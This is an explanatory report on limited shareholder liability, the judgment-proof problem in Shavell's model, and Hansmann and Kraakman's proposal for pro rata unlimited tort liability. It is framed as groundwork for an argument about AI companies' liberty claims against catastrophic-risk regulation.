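# Limited liability, catastrophic risk and the liberty claims of AI companies

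## What limited liability is, and the argument built on it

Limited liability is the rule that a company's shareholders are not personally liable for its debts, so they can lose only what they invested. Almost every country's law now contains some version of it. The rule covers both money the company borrows and damages it owes to people it has injured. When those damages exceed the company's assets, victims cannot claim the shareholders' personal wealth, so the victims or the public bear the rest.

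Lawyers and economists have disagreed for decades about whether that outcome is justified. The outcome also supports an argument that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) cannot consistently demand complete freedom from rules meant to prevent a disaster if their owners accept a legal cap on what they would pay for one.

### Companies, shareholders and unpaid claims

A company is a legal person separate from its owners. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow, and sue and be sued in its own name, and it continues when its owners die or sell their shares. Shareholders own shares in the company rather than its assets. A share usually gives its holder a vote on who runs the company, a portion of any profits it pays out and, if it closes, a portion of whatever remains after everyone else has been paid.

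This separateness is older than limited liability. In 1765, the English jurist William Blackstone listed the core powers that came with incorporation, such as holding land and suing in the corporate name. The legal historian Harris (2020) points out in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability* that the list did not include a cap on what members owe. A legislature can create companies that are separate persons and still make shareholders liable for the companies' debts. Britain's Companies Act 2006 provides for both the ordinary company limited by shares, whose members owe only what they have not yet paid for those shares, and the "unlimited company", whose members have no limit on their liability. Unlimited companies are "fairly rare", according to the Insolvency Service's *Types of Companies* (2011), part of a British government manual.

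Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, stockholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless its founding certificate makes them so, or unless they are liable "by reason of their own conduct or acts". The cap therefore protects people only as owners. A shareholder who personally tips poison into a river is still liable for doing so. The company's own liability is not capped, so it owes the full damages even if paying them takes all its assets.

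Suppose ten people each put $1 million into a company that hauls chemicals, and the company spends the $10 million on trucks and a depot. A tank ruptures and does $100 million of harm to a nearby town. If we ignore insurance, legal costs and other debts, and the trucks and depot sell for what they cost, the company can pay only $10 million of the $100 million it owes. Each investor loses $1 million, and the townspeople, or the taxpayers who help them, bear the other $90 million. The town can't collect more from the investors, even if one of them has another $500 million in the bank. In an ordinary partnership, it could have collected the missing $90 million from that investor alone, because partners traditionally bear joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of those liable.

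A company that cannot pay its debts is insolvent, and many insolvent companies end in liquidation. Someone sells the company's assets, pays as much of its debt as the money covers and closes it, according to *Protecting yourself when you supply goods and services on credit*, a guide from the Australian corporate regulator, ASIC. The law sets the order of payment. In Britain, lenders with a fixed charge over a particular asset, such as a mortgage, are paid first from the value of that asset, according to The Gazette's *Who gets paid first when a company goes into liquidation?* Unsecured creditors are seventh in its list of nine, and shareholders are last.

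People injured by a company are usually unsecured creditors. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that tort claimants in American bankruptcies are paid after secured creditors and share what is left with the general creditors in proportion to their claims. Under that ranking, if the haulage company had borrowed $6 million of its $10 million from a bank, with the trucks and depot as security, the bank would recover its $6 million and the town would get $4 million. The shareholders would have put only $4 million at risk.

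After the company closes, there may be no one left to sue. American states commonly let claimants pursue the former shareholders for three to five years, but only up to the value of what they received when the company wound up. Hansmann and Kraakman note that many hazards from products and factories stay hidden longer than that.

### Creditors who can charge for the risk, and creditors who cannot

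A bank that lends to the haulage company is a contract creditor, meaning a lender, supplier or other party who agreed to deal with the company and could price the risk of not being paid. If the bank sees a one-in-ten chance that the company will fail and repay nothing, it can break even by charging about $11 of interest on each $100, because nine in ten such loans will bring back $111 each. It can also ask for collateral, restrict the dividends the company pays, or require the owners to guarantee the loan personally, which owners of small companies often do. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore do not object to limited liability toward contract creditors. In their view, it lets owners and lenders divide the risk in whatever way suits both.

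Some scholars doubt that pricing works this smoothly. Carney's (1998) literature review, *Limited Liability*, reports that some treat small suppliers as if they had no choice, because checking each customer's finances would cost them too much. Carney disagrees, arguing that a supplier can watch whether the monthly bills get paid, spread its risk over many customers, and benefit from the restrictions that bigger lenders negotiate. The legal scholar Millon uses behavioral economics to argue, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, that shareholders do gain at the expense of contract creditors.

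The townspeople's case leaves much less room for dispute. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently causing injury, for which the victim can sue for damages. A tort creditor is someone owed damages for a tort, who never chose to deal with the company or set terms for the risk. A pedestrian hit by a company's truck cannot check the company's finances beforehand or charge it more for having little capital. The owners alone decide how much of their property to expose to her claim, which is the problem Hansmann and Kraakman see in the rule.

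Customers and employees are harder to classify because they have a contract with the company but may still suffer an injury that courts treat as a tort. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether they could have assessed the danger beforehand and refused the contract. A worker who knowingly took a risky job for higher pay would then count as a contract creditor, while one whose employer concealed toxic dust would count as a tort creditor.

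Whether the company owes the town anything depends on the standard the court applies. Under negligence, a company is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the town would have to show, for instance, that the company skipped an inspection of the tank. Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so it would owe damages even if it had inspected the tank every morning. The cap works the same way under both standards. If the company has only a tenth of the money it owes, the town collects only a tenth of its damages, even if it wins under strict liability.

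In exceptional cases, courts hold shareholders liable for a company's debts despite limited liability. Lawyers call this veil piercing. Typical grounds are that the owners mixed the company's money with their own or misled outsiders about whom they were dealing with. In some jurisdictions, giving the company too little capital can be enough. Courts pierce the veil mostly in companies with few shareholders and in subsidiaries (companies that another company owns). Carney reports that it virtually never happens in large companies with publicly traded shares.

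Even owners of very small companies often keep their limited liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, and in similar cases, courts refused to make the shareholders of thinly financed taxi companies pay for the drivers' negligence. The cabs carried the minimum insurance that state law required, which typically covered a small fraction of the losses from a serious accident.

### How the rule became general

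In early nineteenth-century England, manufacturers struggled to obtain corporate charters, so large firms commonly operated as unincorporated joint stock companies, with transferable shares and unlimited liability for their members. An 1844 act let companies incorporate by registering, but their members' liability remained unlimited. In 1855, the UK Parliament's *Limited Liability Act* allowed members of joint stock companies to limit their liability. Massachusetts, a leading industrial state, ended unlimited liability for manufacturers in 1830, and most American states had adopted limited liability by the 1850s.

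The usual explanation is that industry needed capital. According to the Open University teaching text *Limited liability*, investors hesitated to risk their personal assets as well as their stake, and Parliament hoped to draw more of them into railways, canals and similar ventures. There were other reasons for the reform. Some philanthropists wanted a safe place for working people's savings, and by 1855 English firms were already registering under French and American law to get limited liability. *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England*, a doctoral thesis, describes a covert campaign that a solicitor, a shipowner and a politician began in early 1853. Bryer (1997), in *The Mercantile Laws Commission of 1854*, argues that the reform served wealthy people who wanted to invest. Opponents of the reform predicted reckless speculation and fraud.

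The full modern cap on shareholders' liability became uniform only in the twentieth century. As Harris shows, the 1855 act permitted limited liability but did not require it, and for decades many companies issued shares that buyers paid for only in part. If a company failed, its creditors could claim the unpaid part. In a sample of British companies from 1897, shareholders had on average paid in 70 percent of the capital. In 1911 Nicholas Murray Butler, the president of Columbia University, ranked the limited liability corporation above steam and electricity as a discovery.

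The English debate focused on investors, lenders and managers and gave little attention to accident victims, although Carney notes that the railways' exposure to heavy accident claims was one early justification for the cap. Torts large enough to bankrupt a publicly traded company were presumably rare. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that lawmakers applied a rule that suited contract creditors to tort creditors as well, without much thought about the difference.

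### The argument in four premises and a conclusion

Companies that oppose safety rules can appeal to a liberty right, which is a claim to act without state interference, such as freedom of speech, research or enterprise. The argument from limited liability challenges that appeal. No single published work appears to set out the argument in full for AI. Its first three premises are familiar from writing on company law. The fourth premise and the conclusion are a reconstruction of what a critic of AI companies would have to add.

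1. The law caps what a company's owners pay for the harm the company does.
2. The cap is a benefit that the law confers on them.
3. The cap shifts expected losses onto people who did not consent to bear them.
4. A claim to act without interference presupposes answering for the harm one does.
5. So firms with the cap cannot claim full liberty against rules meant to prevent that harm.

In premise 3, an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If the haulage company has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of causing its $100 million spill, the expected loss is $1 million a year. The owners bear $100,000 of that and other people bear $900,000, even in years without a spill. The $900,000 is an externalized cost, meaning a cost that falls on people other than those who choose an activity and profit from it.

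Premise 4 is a moral claim that no company statute contains. It reflects the everyday idea that a man who wants his neighbors to leave him alone with his bonfire normally accepts that he will pay for their fence if it burns. The conclusion concerns only "full" liberty and rules aimed at the harm that the owners would not pay for, so a company could accept it and still object to a rule that is badly designed or has some other purpose.

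The next section covers an economic question, whether the cap only moves losses from one group to another or also increases total losses by making firms less careful. After that comes Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal to make each shareholder liable for unpaid tort damages in proportion to the shares held, followed by whether victims could collect from thousands of scattered shareholders and whether managers, lenders or insurers might pay instead. The report then covers the evidence on what limited and unlimited liability have done in practice, and finally the dispute over premise 2, since some scholars deny that the cap is a privilege.

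The later sections, on catastrophe and AI, examine which harms no payment could repair, and whether AI developers have the assets and insurance to pay for the rest. They then cover which rights these companies have claimed in court, and whether judges give a company's rights less weight because of limited liability. Premise 4 and the step from it to the conclusion come last because they depend on the earlier findings. The final section sets out how much of the argument holds.

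## How a cap on what a firm can lose weakens its care

The haulage company with $10 million in assets loses the same amount whether its tank does $10 million of harm or $100 million. Its owners gain nothing from a precaution that would shrink a $100 million spill to a $20 million one, and they get only a tenth of the benefit from a precaution that makes the $100 million spill less likely. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay the damages it may owe. If judgment-proof firms take less care, the cap causes some accidents as well as affecting who pays for them.

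### Shavell's model

The standard analysis comes from the economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In a simplified version of his model, a firm has assets w and might cause an accident that does harm L. It spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · L

The best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. Under strict liability the firm owes L after any accident, but it cannot pay more than w. A firm that cares only about its average costs, which economists call risk-neutral, therefore minimizes a different sum:

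x + p(x) · min(w, L)

Here min(w, L) means the smaller of w and L. If the firm's assets, w, are at least as large as the harm, L, the two sums are identical, and the firm chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. If w is smaller than L, the firm ignores part of the harm. A firm whose assets cover a fifth of the harm stops spending when another dollar would still prevent five dollars of expected harm. Shavell shows that a firm with few enough assets takes no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

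Suppose an accident at a plant would do $10 billion of harm and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. Spending an extra $50 million a year on care would cut the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, so society would gain $100 million at a cost of $50 million. But a firm with $2 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected payment would fall only from $40 million a year (2 percent of $2 billion) to $20 million. The firm declines to spend the $50 million because it would save only $20 million.

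Under strict liability, the extra care saves a firm 1 percent of its assets each year, which matches the $50 million cost only if the firm has $5 billion. Under negligence, the threshold is half as high, because a firm that has spent the $50 million has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if the accident happens. Care therefore removes the whole 2 percent chance of losing its assets, which is worth $50 million to a firm with $2.5 billion. A firm with $3 billion would take the extra care under negligence but not under strict liability, while the firm with $2 billion would not take it under either rule.

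The advantage of a negligence rule depends on whether courts can tell which firms were careless. If a careless firm had only an even chance of losing its case, the threshold would go back up to $5 billion.

Shavell's model treats care as effort that leaves the firm's assets intact. In practice, care often costs money that victims could otherwise have collected, so they in effect pay for part of it. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) showed that such a firm may take too little care or too much. The firm's discount on care is tiny when accidents are rare, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) also notes about catastrophes. In the example, the $50 million spent on care reduces what victims collect only in the one year in a hundred when an accident happens despite the extra care. That is worth $500,000 a year to the firm and lowers the threshold under strict liability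 from $5 billion to $4.95 billion. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, counting care as a money cost can also reverse Shavell's ranking, so that strict liability produces more care than negligence, but with the numbers used here negligence still has the lower threshold.

### Entering a business that does more harm than good

The cap also affects who goes into a hazardous business. Suppose the plant earns $100 million a year before the cost of extra care and damages. Without the extra care, it causes $200 million a year in expected harm, so society loses $100 million. With the extra care, which costs $50 million, expected harm falls to $100 million and society still loses $50 million. Nobody should run this plant, but it is a good investment for the firm with $2 billion. Without the extra care, that firm expects to pay only $40 million a year in damages and keeps $60 million.

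Whether a richer firm would also run the plant depends on the liability rule:

| Firm's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Runs the plant without extra care; society loses $100 million a year | Runs the plant without extra care; society loses $100 million a year |
| $3 billion | Runs the plant without extra care; society loses $100 million a year | Runs the plant with extra care; society loses $50 million a year |
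| $6 billion | Stays out; society loses nothing | Runs the plant with extra care; society loses $50 million a year |

Strict liability keeps the $6 billion firm out because damages and care together would cost it at least $110 million a year. Negligence doesn't keep it out, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it still causes. Shavell notes that negligence has this flaw even when every firm can pay in full. So negligence is better at getting a thinly financed firm to take care, but strict liability is better at keeping a well-financed firm out of a business that isn't worth having.

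Hansmann and Kraakman say that when a firm survives only because of the cap, its victims are subsidizing it. In the example, the subsidy to the $2 billion firm is $160 million a year, more than the plant earns.

The cap also makes a gamble more attractive as the stakes rise. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, imagines an investment with a 90 percent chance of earning $100 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $900 million. Its expected value is zero, and an investor with $900 million, who would bear the whole loss, has no reason to make it. If both the gain and the loss are five times as large, the expected value for society is still zero, but the investor can still lose only $900 million, so the investment is worth $360 million to him.

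Nothing so far depends on company law, because anyone can owe more than they own. Now suppose the investor can run the business through a company that needs only $100 million of capital. Limited liability protects his other $800 million, and the investment becomes worth $440 million to him. The extra $80 million comes entirely from other people. In terms of Shavell's model, limited liability lets owners choose a small w even when they are rich.

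### Firms that are too large or too small

A firm that escapes part of its accident costs may grow too large, but Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this depends on the kind of accident, because expansion has two effects. It creates new risks, whose cost the owners bear only in part. It also adds to the assets that victims can claim, including victims of the risks the firm was already running.

When an accident is unlikely but would do enormous harm, the effect of the new risks can be the larger one. Suppose the $2 billion firm can add a $100 million unit that raises the yearly chance of its $10 billion accident from 2 to 3 percent. Expected harm rises by $100 million a year, but the firm's own expected payment rises by only $23 million, from $40 million to $63 million. If the unit earns $30 million a year, the firm will build it. Hansmann and Kraakman's example of this kind of risk is the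 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

Where smaller accidents are frequent, the risk of losing new assets to accident claims usually matters more. Suppose a taxi company with $1 million in assets has a one-in-three chance each year of owing $1.5 million. If it buys another cab for $30,000, there is a one-in-three chance that the new cab will go to people injured by the cabs it already had, an expected cost of $10,000 a year. The company may stay small to avoid this cost, but the industry will still be too big because it will contain too many small companies.

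An owner who can put each cab into a separate company at no cost doesn't face this problem. Victims of the older cabs can't collect from the new cab's company, so the cap no longer gives the owner a reason to keep the whole business small.

### Ways to put fewer assets at risk

Splitting a business into companies is one of several ways to lower w without giving up the business. If a parent company with $20 billion owns the plant directly, it can pay for the whole $10 billion accident, so it spends the $50 million on care, or closes the plant if the earnings are too low. If it moves the plant into a subsidiary with $2 billion, accident victims normally cannot reach the other $18 billion, and the extra care stops being worthwhile. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous waste companies openly acknowledged using subsidiaries in this way. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of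 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil, which would keep the liability for spills outside Shell.

Debt has a similar effect. If the $2 billion firm has borrowed $1.2 billion against its plant, the lender is paid first, leaving only $800 million for victims. The extra care now saves the firm $8 million a year instead of $20 million. The lender has little reason to object, since it expects to get its money back even after an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that the cap, together with this order of payment, encourages firms to borrow more than they otherwise would. If victims were paid before lenders, lenders would charge for the risk of an accident, and borrowing would no longer shift the cost to victims.

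Owners can also close the firm and take their money out, which puts it beyond the reach of anyone whose injury comes to light after the deadline for suing former shareholders. If they instead sell the business as a going concern, the law may make the buyer inherit its liabilities, so the buyer will pay less if those look large. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that owners can avoid this discount by selling the machines and land separately, when these would fetch as much as the whole business. Such owners need not consider long-run claims, so w is effectively zero.

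Even a firm that stays open can pay out what it earns. Simkovic compares dividends, interest and high salaries to a one-way valve, because money leaves the firm in good years and does not come back in bad ones. The $2 billion firm would stay at $2 billion if it paid out all its profit, but if it kept $100 million of profit every year, it would have $5 billion after thirty years, enough to make the extra care worthwhile under strict liability.

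### Why firms buy too little insurance

Insurance could in principle solve the problem, because the insurer would pay the victims and charge the firm for the risk, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the firm did not take the extra care, full cover for the $10 billion accident would cost at least $200 million a year, the amount the insurer would expect to pay out. Without insurance, the firm expects to pay $40 million a year. Four-fifths of the $200 million would therefore cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

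Shavell shows that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no liability insurance. Risk-averse owners, who would pay extra to avoid a large loss, do buy it once their assets are high enough. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the extra care, it can cut the premium by $100 million, and the firm will spend $50 million to get the discount. If the insurer can't check, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005), making insurance compulsory tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

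Firms buy liability insurance, but usually with low limits. In 1990 an executive at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman about some 350,000 policies it had sold to businesses outside the Fortune 500. Basic cover ranged from about $300,000 to $1 million per accident, and only about 2.5 percent of the firms had bought an extra $5 million or more. Aetna paid out the full cover on only about 100 claims a year, which might suggest that the limits were high enough.

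Hansmann and Kraakman explain why that number could be misleading. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets and $50 million of insurance does $150 million of harm, and the victims have a two-in-three chance of winning at trial. The most they can collect is $60 million, so a trial is worth $40 million to them on average, and they will accept an offer of $45 million from the insurer. If they could collect in full from the owners, the claim would be worth $100 million, so the cap has cost them $55 million. A count of bankruptcies or exhausted policies would miss this case, because the firm stays in business and the insurer pays less than its limit.

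### Whether other pressures make up for the cap

Much of this analysis assumes risk-neutral owners. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that the cap does less damage when owners are risk-averse and cannot buy insurance. Someone with her life savings in one small company may be very careful even if she could lose only half of what her victims would. Making her liable for all of their losses could deter her from running a useful business. It might also be better for the victims to bear some of the risk, if they can do so more easily. Hansmann and Kraakman add that Shavell's best level of care is the best for risk-neutral people, so a risk-averse owner who falls short of it is not necessarily taking too little care.

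They do not think this justifies the cap. Courts could reduce damages for small firms directly, most businesses can buy insurance, and the cap still tempts people to work through companies with hardly any capital. The qualification is also weakest for the largest firms. A big parent company can absorb the loss of one subsidiary, and shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Simkovic gives the example of an investor with small stakes in thousands of nuclear plants, each a separate company with an independent chance of disaster. Even if she is risk-averse, she should prefer that they all skimp on maintenance, because the savings are nearly certain and no single disaster costs her much.

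Reputation may restrain a firm that sells to the people it endangers, because customers who learn that a product is dangerous can stop buying it. People who live near a plant usually aren't its customers, and the evidence on pollution suggests that those who are seldom punish the firm for harming its neighbors. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they owed in legal penalties, so damaged reputation could explain little of the loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed that result and found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent data either. Customers might react more strongly to a disaster, since most violations are far from catastrophic, but if the disaster has already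 closed the firm, its owners have nothing more to lose from a damaged reputation.

Future profits give a firm a better reason to be careful. If the $2 billion firm expects future profits worth another $3 billion today, and bankruptcy would wipe them out, its owners have $5 billion to lose, just enough to make the extra care worthwhile under strict liability. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the wish to survive can even lead a firm to take too much care. But when a firm is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident, spending on safety makes failure more likely, so the same wish can lead it to take even less care than Shavell's model predicts.

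Managers have a personal reason for caution too, since they cannot spread their careers over many companies as shareholders spread their money. Hansmann and Kraakman think managers' fear for their jobs might explain why large public companies buy liability insurance when their shareholders could bear the risk. But the cover is modest. Around 1990 most Fortune 500 companies had less than $200 million, enough for a loss that would badly hurt a year's earnings but not for one that would bankrupt them. Pay linked to the share price also encourages managers to take the risks that shareholders prefer, and a manager may keep her job through a bankruptcy if the business is still worth running.

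Short tenures weaken the fear further. A manager who runs the example plant for five years has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the accident if she skips the extra care, and 5 percent if she pays for it. So about nine times in ten, a manager who skips it leaves before the accident happens, having reported $250 million more in profit. If the harm takes twenty years to come to light, she will almost certainly have left.

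## Hansmann and Kraakman's case for unlimited tort liability

If reputation, future profits and cautious managers only partly replace the care that the cap on shareholders' liability removes, lawmakers could remove the cap. Critics before 1991 mostly wanted to keep limited liability as the general rule, with exceptions for cases such as environmental damage or companies with few shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed ending it for torts in every company, from a one-owner taxi firm to the largest listed corporation. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to her shares, a rule known as pro rata unlimited liability.

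Hansmann and Kraakman argue that "there may be no persuasive reasons" to prefer limited liability to unlimited liability for torts. They wrote that the available evidence could not settle whether unlimited liability would be better, but that the usual arguments for limited liability were so weak that its defenders should now have to justify it. Verstein (2024), in *Incorporating Responsibility*, notes that the article came twentieth in a 2015 list of the most-cited articles on private law.

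The proposal keeps limited liability for contract debts, as a default that owners can waive, partly because it can make borrowing cheaper. For example, if a large firm puts its shipping business in a separate company, a bank that knows shipping can lend to that business without studying the others. Hansmann and Kraakman add that limited liability for torts can reduce this benefit, because it gives the firm a reason to put every dangerous activity in its own company, even when dividing the firm differently would make borrowing cheaper.

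### The standard defense of the cap

Hansmann and Kraakman had to answer the defense of limited liability that Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Fischel, a law professor, made in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). Easterbrook and Fischel observe that large public companies bring together managers who lack capital and investors who lack the skill to manage. They argue that capping investors' liability makes this arrangement cheaper in several ways.

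One benefit of limited liability is that investors need to do less monitoring. An investor who can lose only her $1,000 stake has little reason to check on managers. If she could lose everything she owns, she would watch them more closely. She would also have to watch the other shareholders, because the poorer they became, the more of the company's debts she might have to pay.

The cap also makes shares easy to trade. A share entitles any owner to the same income, so it can have a single market price, and most investors can accept that price without doing their own research. Without the cap, Easterbrook and Fischel argue, a share would be worth less to a rich person, who has more for creditors to take. That would hamper takeovers, in which a bidder buys enough shares in a badly run company to replace its managers. Bidders are usually richer than the people they buy from, and they might have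 to negotiate a different price with each seller. Managers who no longer feared a takeover would have less reason to run the company well.

Finally, the cap lets investors reduce their risk by spreading their money over many companies. If a single bankruptcy could cost an investor her whole fortune, each additional company would add to the danger, so she would hold shares in only a few. Companies would then have to pay more for capital, and managers would turn down some risky projects that were worth pursuing.

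Easterbrook and Fischel concede that accident victims, unlike lenders, receive nothing in advance for bearing the risk of not being paid. They call this "a real cost of limited liability" but think insurance reduces it, and they say no data on its size existed. They also rely on the survival of limited liability. Owners of small companies often guarantee loans personally, so limited liability is easy to give up by contract, and they argue that some large companies would have done so if it were worthwhile.

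That is good evidence about loans but poor evidence about torts, because future accident victims don't take part in the bargain. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that most of the careful writing in favor of limited liability, including this article, was mainly about contract creditors.

Easterbrook and Fischel accept that limited liability lacks most of its advantages when a few owners run the business themselves. They say the same of subsidiaries, since letting creditors reach a parent company's assets "does not create unlimited liability for any people". The serious disagreement is therefore about companies with many scattered shareholders.

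### The hotel example

Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the standard objections assume the wrong kind of unlimited liability. They imagine a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5 percent of the shares and two hoteliers with little money own the other 95 percent. A fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200 million. (The example loosely follows the litigation over a fire at the Dupont Plaza Hotel in San Juan.)

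Under joint and several liability, the victims can demand the whole $200 million from the investor. She can then ask the hoteliers for their share, but they do not have it. Under pro rata liability, she owes only 5 percent, or $10 million. The hoteliers owe the other $190 million, and the victims will never recover most of it.

Joint and several liability is clearly better for these victims. It also gives the investor a strong reason to check that the hotel has enough insurance before she buys her shares. Under the pro rata rule, a rich investor and a poor one can still profit together from a business that does more harm than good. Hansmann and Kraakman suppose that the rich investor puts up 40 percent of the capital and receives 50 percent of the shares. The extra shares compensate her for exposing her fortune to half of any unpaid damages. The poor investor will never pay the other half,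 and the extra shares also give the rich investor part of what the pair gain from that.

If every shareholder can pay, victims receive the same total under either rule, and the main difference is who has to collect it. For companies with only a few owners, Hansmann and Kraakman found it hard to choose between the rules. For public companies, they considered the pro rata rule clearly superior. Because they wanted a single rule for all companies, they chose pro rata for companies with few owners too.

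### What would happen to the stock market

Suppose the firm with $2 billion in assets has 100 million shares, each worth $20. If its plant did $10 billion of harm, the firm's assets would leave $8 billion unpaid. Under the pro rata rule, shareholders would owe $80 a share, so each share exposes its owner to a loss of $100, including the $20 the share was worth. That figure is the same for a billionaire and a schoolteacher, as long as both can pay, and it does not depend on the other shareholders' wealth. Shares can therefore still trade at a single price, and nobody needs to investigate the other owners.

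Diversification still works too, because an investor's liability depends on how many shares she holds. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophe was unlikely to cost more than about five times what a public company was worth, the same ratio as in the plant example. At that ratio, an investor with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000. An institution with 0.2 percent of its money in the company would lose 1 percent. Hansmann and Kraakman regarded losses of this size as serious but within the range of ordinary market swings.

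This reassurance depends on the assumed ratio of damages to the company's value. If the damages were twenty times that value, the small investor's 5 percent stake would cost her the entire $100,000.

Hansmann and Kraakman respond to some writers' fear that ordinary people would abandon shares altogether, however remote the danger. They argue that people already face unlimited personal liability whenever they drive a car, and few seem to buy exceptionally high insurance cover. Nervous investors could move their money into mutual funds, which pool many people's savings and spread them widely. If a fund could not pay, its investors would be legally liable, since otherwise anyone could escape liability by holding shares through a company with almost no assets. But a large, diversified fund could pay its part with little effect on its investors.

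Unlimited liability would harm takeovers more. A bidder who bought 30 percent of the plant company for $600 million could owe another $2.4 billion after an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that large stakes in risky companies would become less attractive and that managers would face less scrutiny as a result, which they call "arguably a real social cost". They expect this effect to be small and confined to unusually dangerous companies, and suggest that states could offset it by relaxing their laws against takeovers. Anyone who did keep a 30 percent stake would also have a strong reason to insist on safety, which would partly make up for the lost scrutiny.

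Easterbrook and Fischel say that society loses when managers reject a project whose benefits exceed its costs. That is true if the costs include harm to outsiders, but a company with limited liability leaves much of that harm out of its calculation. Under the pro rata rule, diversified shareholders would still want managers to accept risky projects that were worthwhile after counting the harm, and to reject the others.

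Hansmann and Kraakman expect owners to get around any rule that lifts the cap on shareholders' liability only for subsidiaries and firms with few owners. Lawmakers might prefer such a rule because judgments large enough to bankrupt a public company are rare. But if it covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, parents would sell 5 percent of the shares to the public. If it covered only majority stakes, a parent could keep 49 percent and still control the firm, as long as the other shareholders were scattered. They predict that an earlier proposal to cover companies with up to 25 significant shareholders would have produced many risky companies with 26 such shareholders.

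Easterbrook and Fischel raise a similar difficulty about taxis. Suppose each cab in a large fleet belongs to a separate company. If courts made the fleet's owner pay for those companies' accidents, a rival with a single cab would have an unfair advantage, because only he could still limit his liability. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would make the rival personally liable too. They predict that the rule would mostly affect parent companies and the owners of small firms, but believe it will work only if it applies to everyone.

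### How the risk would reach managers

In a large company, managers, not shareholders, make safety decisions such as how often to inspect the valves. Unlimited shareholder liability can therefore improve safety only if it influences those managers.

Hansmann and Kraakman expect this to happen mainly through the share price. In the plant example, the extra care costs 50 cents a share each year and halves the 2 percent chance of an accident. With the cap, this reduces the expected loss on each share from 40 cents a year to 20 cents, which is too little to cover the cost of the care, so the shares become less valuable. Under the pro rata rule, the expected loss falls from $2 to $1, and the care makes the shares more valuable. A manager whose pay depends on the share price would gain by making the plant safer. But because this plant earns only $1 a share before care and damages, the shareholders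 would do better still if she closed it.

The share price can reflect a danger only if traders know about it. Hansmann and Kraakman expect that shareholders with more to lose will demand more information, and they note that liability insurers already sell assessments of such risks. This information matters most when the harm will appear only after today's managers have left, because the harm can then affect those managers only through the share price.

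Hansmann and Kraakman reject the objection that it is pointless to charge shareholders who have no control over managers. They consider a company worth $2 billion that does $3 billion of harm. If shareholders should not pay the last $1 billion because they could not have prevented the harm, then the company should not pay the first $2 billion either, because that money also comes from the shareholders, whose shares become worthless. The objection therefore implies that public companies should pay no damages at all, which few people would accept.

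One objection to this answer is that managers who care only about building a large company might fear bankruptcy but be indifferent to anything their shareholders owe afterward, so the extra liability would not affect them. Hansmann and Kraakman say this view is not completely indefensible but implies that for-profit companies behave no differently from nonprofits, which they think most of the evidence contradicts. Even if managers did ignore the liability, investors would put less money into dangerous industries, and those industries would have fewer companies.

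Hansmann and Kraakman think unlimited liability is unlikely to make managers too cautious, because the new liability falls on shareholders and only after the company has run out of money. Unlimited liability would, however, make bankruptcy somewhat more likely, since victims who could collect from shareholders would no longer accept low settlements that keep the company alive.

### Which shareholders would owe the money

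Shares change hands constantly, so the law must specify which shareholders are liable. Suppose Anna owns shares in the plant company in March, when gas escapes and injures thousands of people. She sells her shares to Ben in April. The victims file their first claims in June, Ben sells to Carla in July, and four years later a court orders the company to pay more than it has.

Under an "occurrence" rule, Anna owes the money because she held the shares when the tort happened. This rule is the hardest to evade but also the hardest to apply, because some torts have no single date. Asbestos injured people gradually over ten or twenty years, and a court would have to divide the damages among everyone who had owned a share during that time. Someone who held a share for one day would also remain permanently liable for any tort that happened that day and came to light later.

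Under a "judgment" rule, Carla owes the money. Courts could apply this rule easily, but shareholders would have four years to get rid of their shares. Once the claims seemed to exceed the company's value, shareholders would sell their shares, or even give them away, to people with no assets for the victims to take.

Under a "claims-made" rule, Ben owes the money because he held the shares when the victims filed their claims. Hansmann and Kraakman like the clear notice this rule gives, but it lets Anna escape liability by selling between the accident and the first lawsuit. When claims arrive over many years, the first few might also cause shareholders to rush to sell before the rest are filed.

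Their solution is an "information-based" rule, under which liability attaches at the earliest of three moments:

- when victims file the claims;
- when the company's managers first become aware that such claims are highly likely;
- when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take over its liabilities.

Anna would owe the money because managers would have known in March that lawsuits were coming. The dissolution provision keeps owners liable if they close a company before a hidden hazard comes to light. Courts would then no longer need to make the buyers of a business inherit claims they had not agreed to accept.

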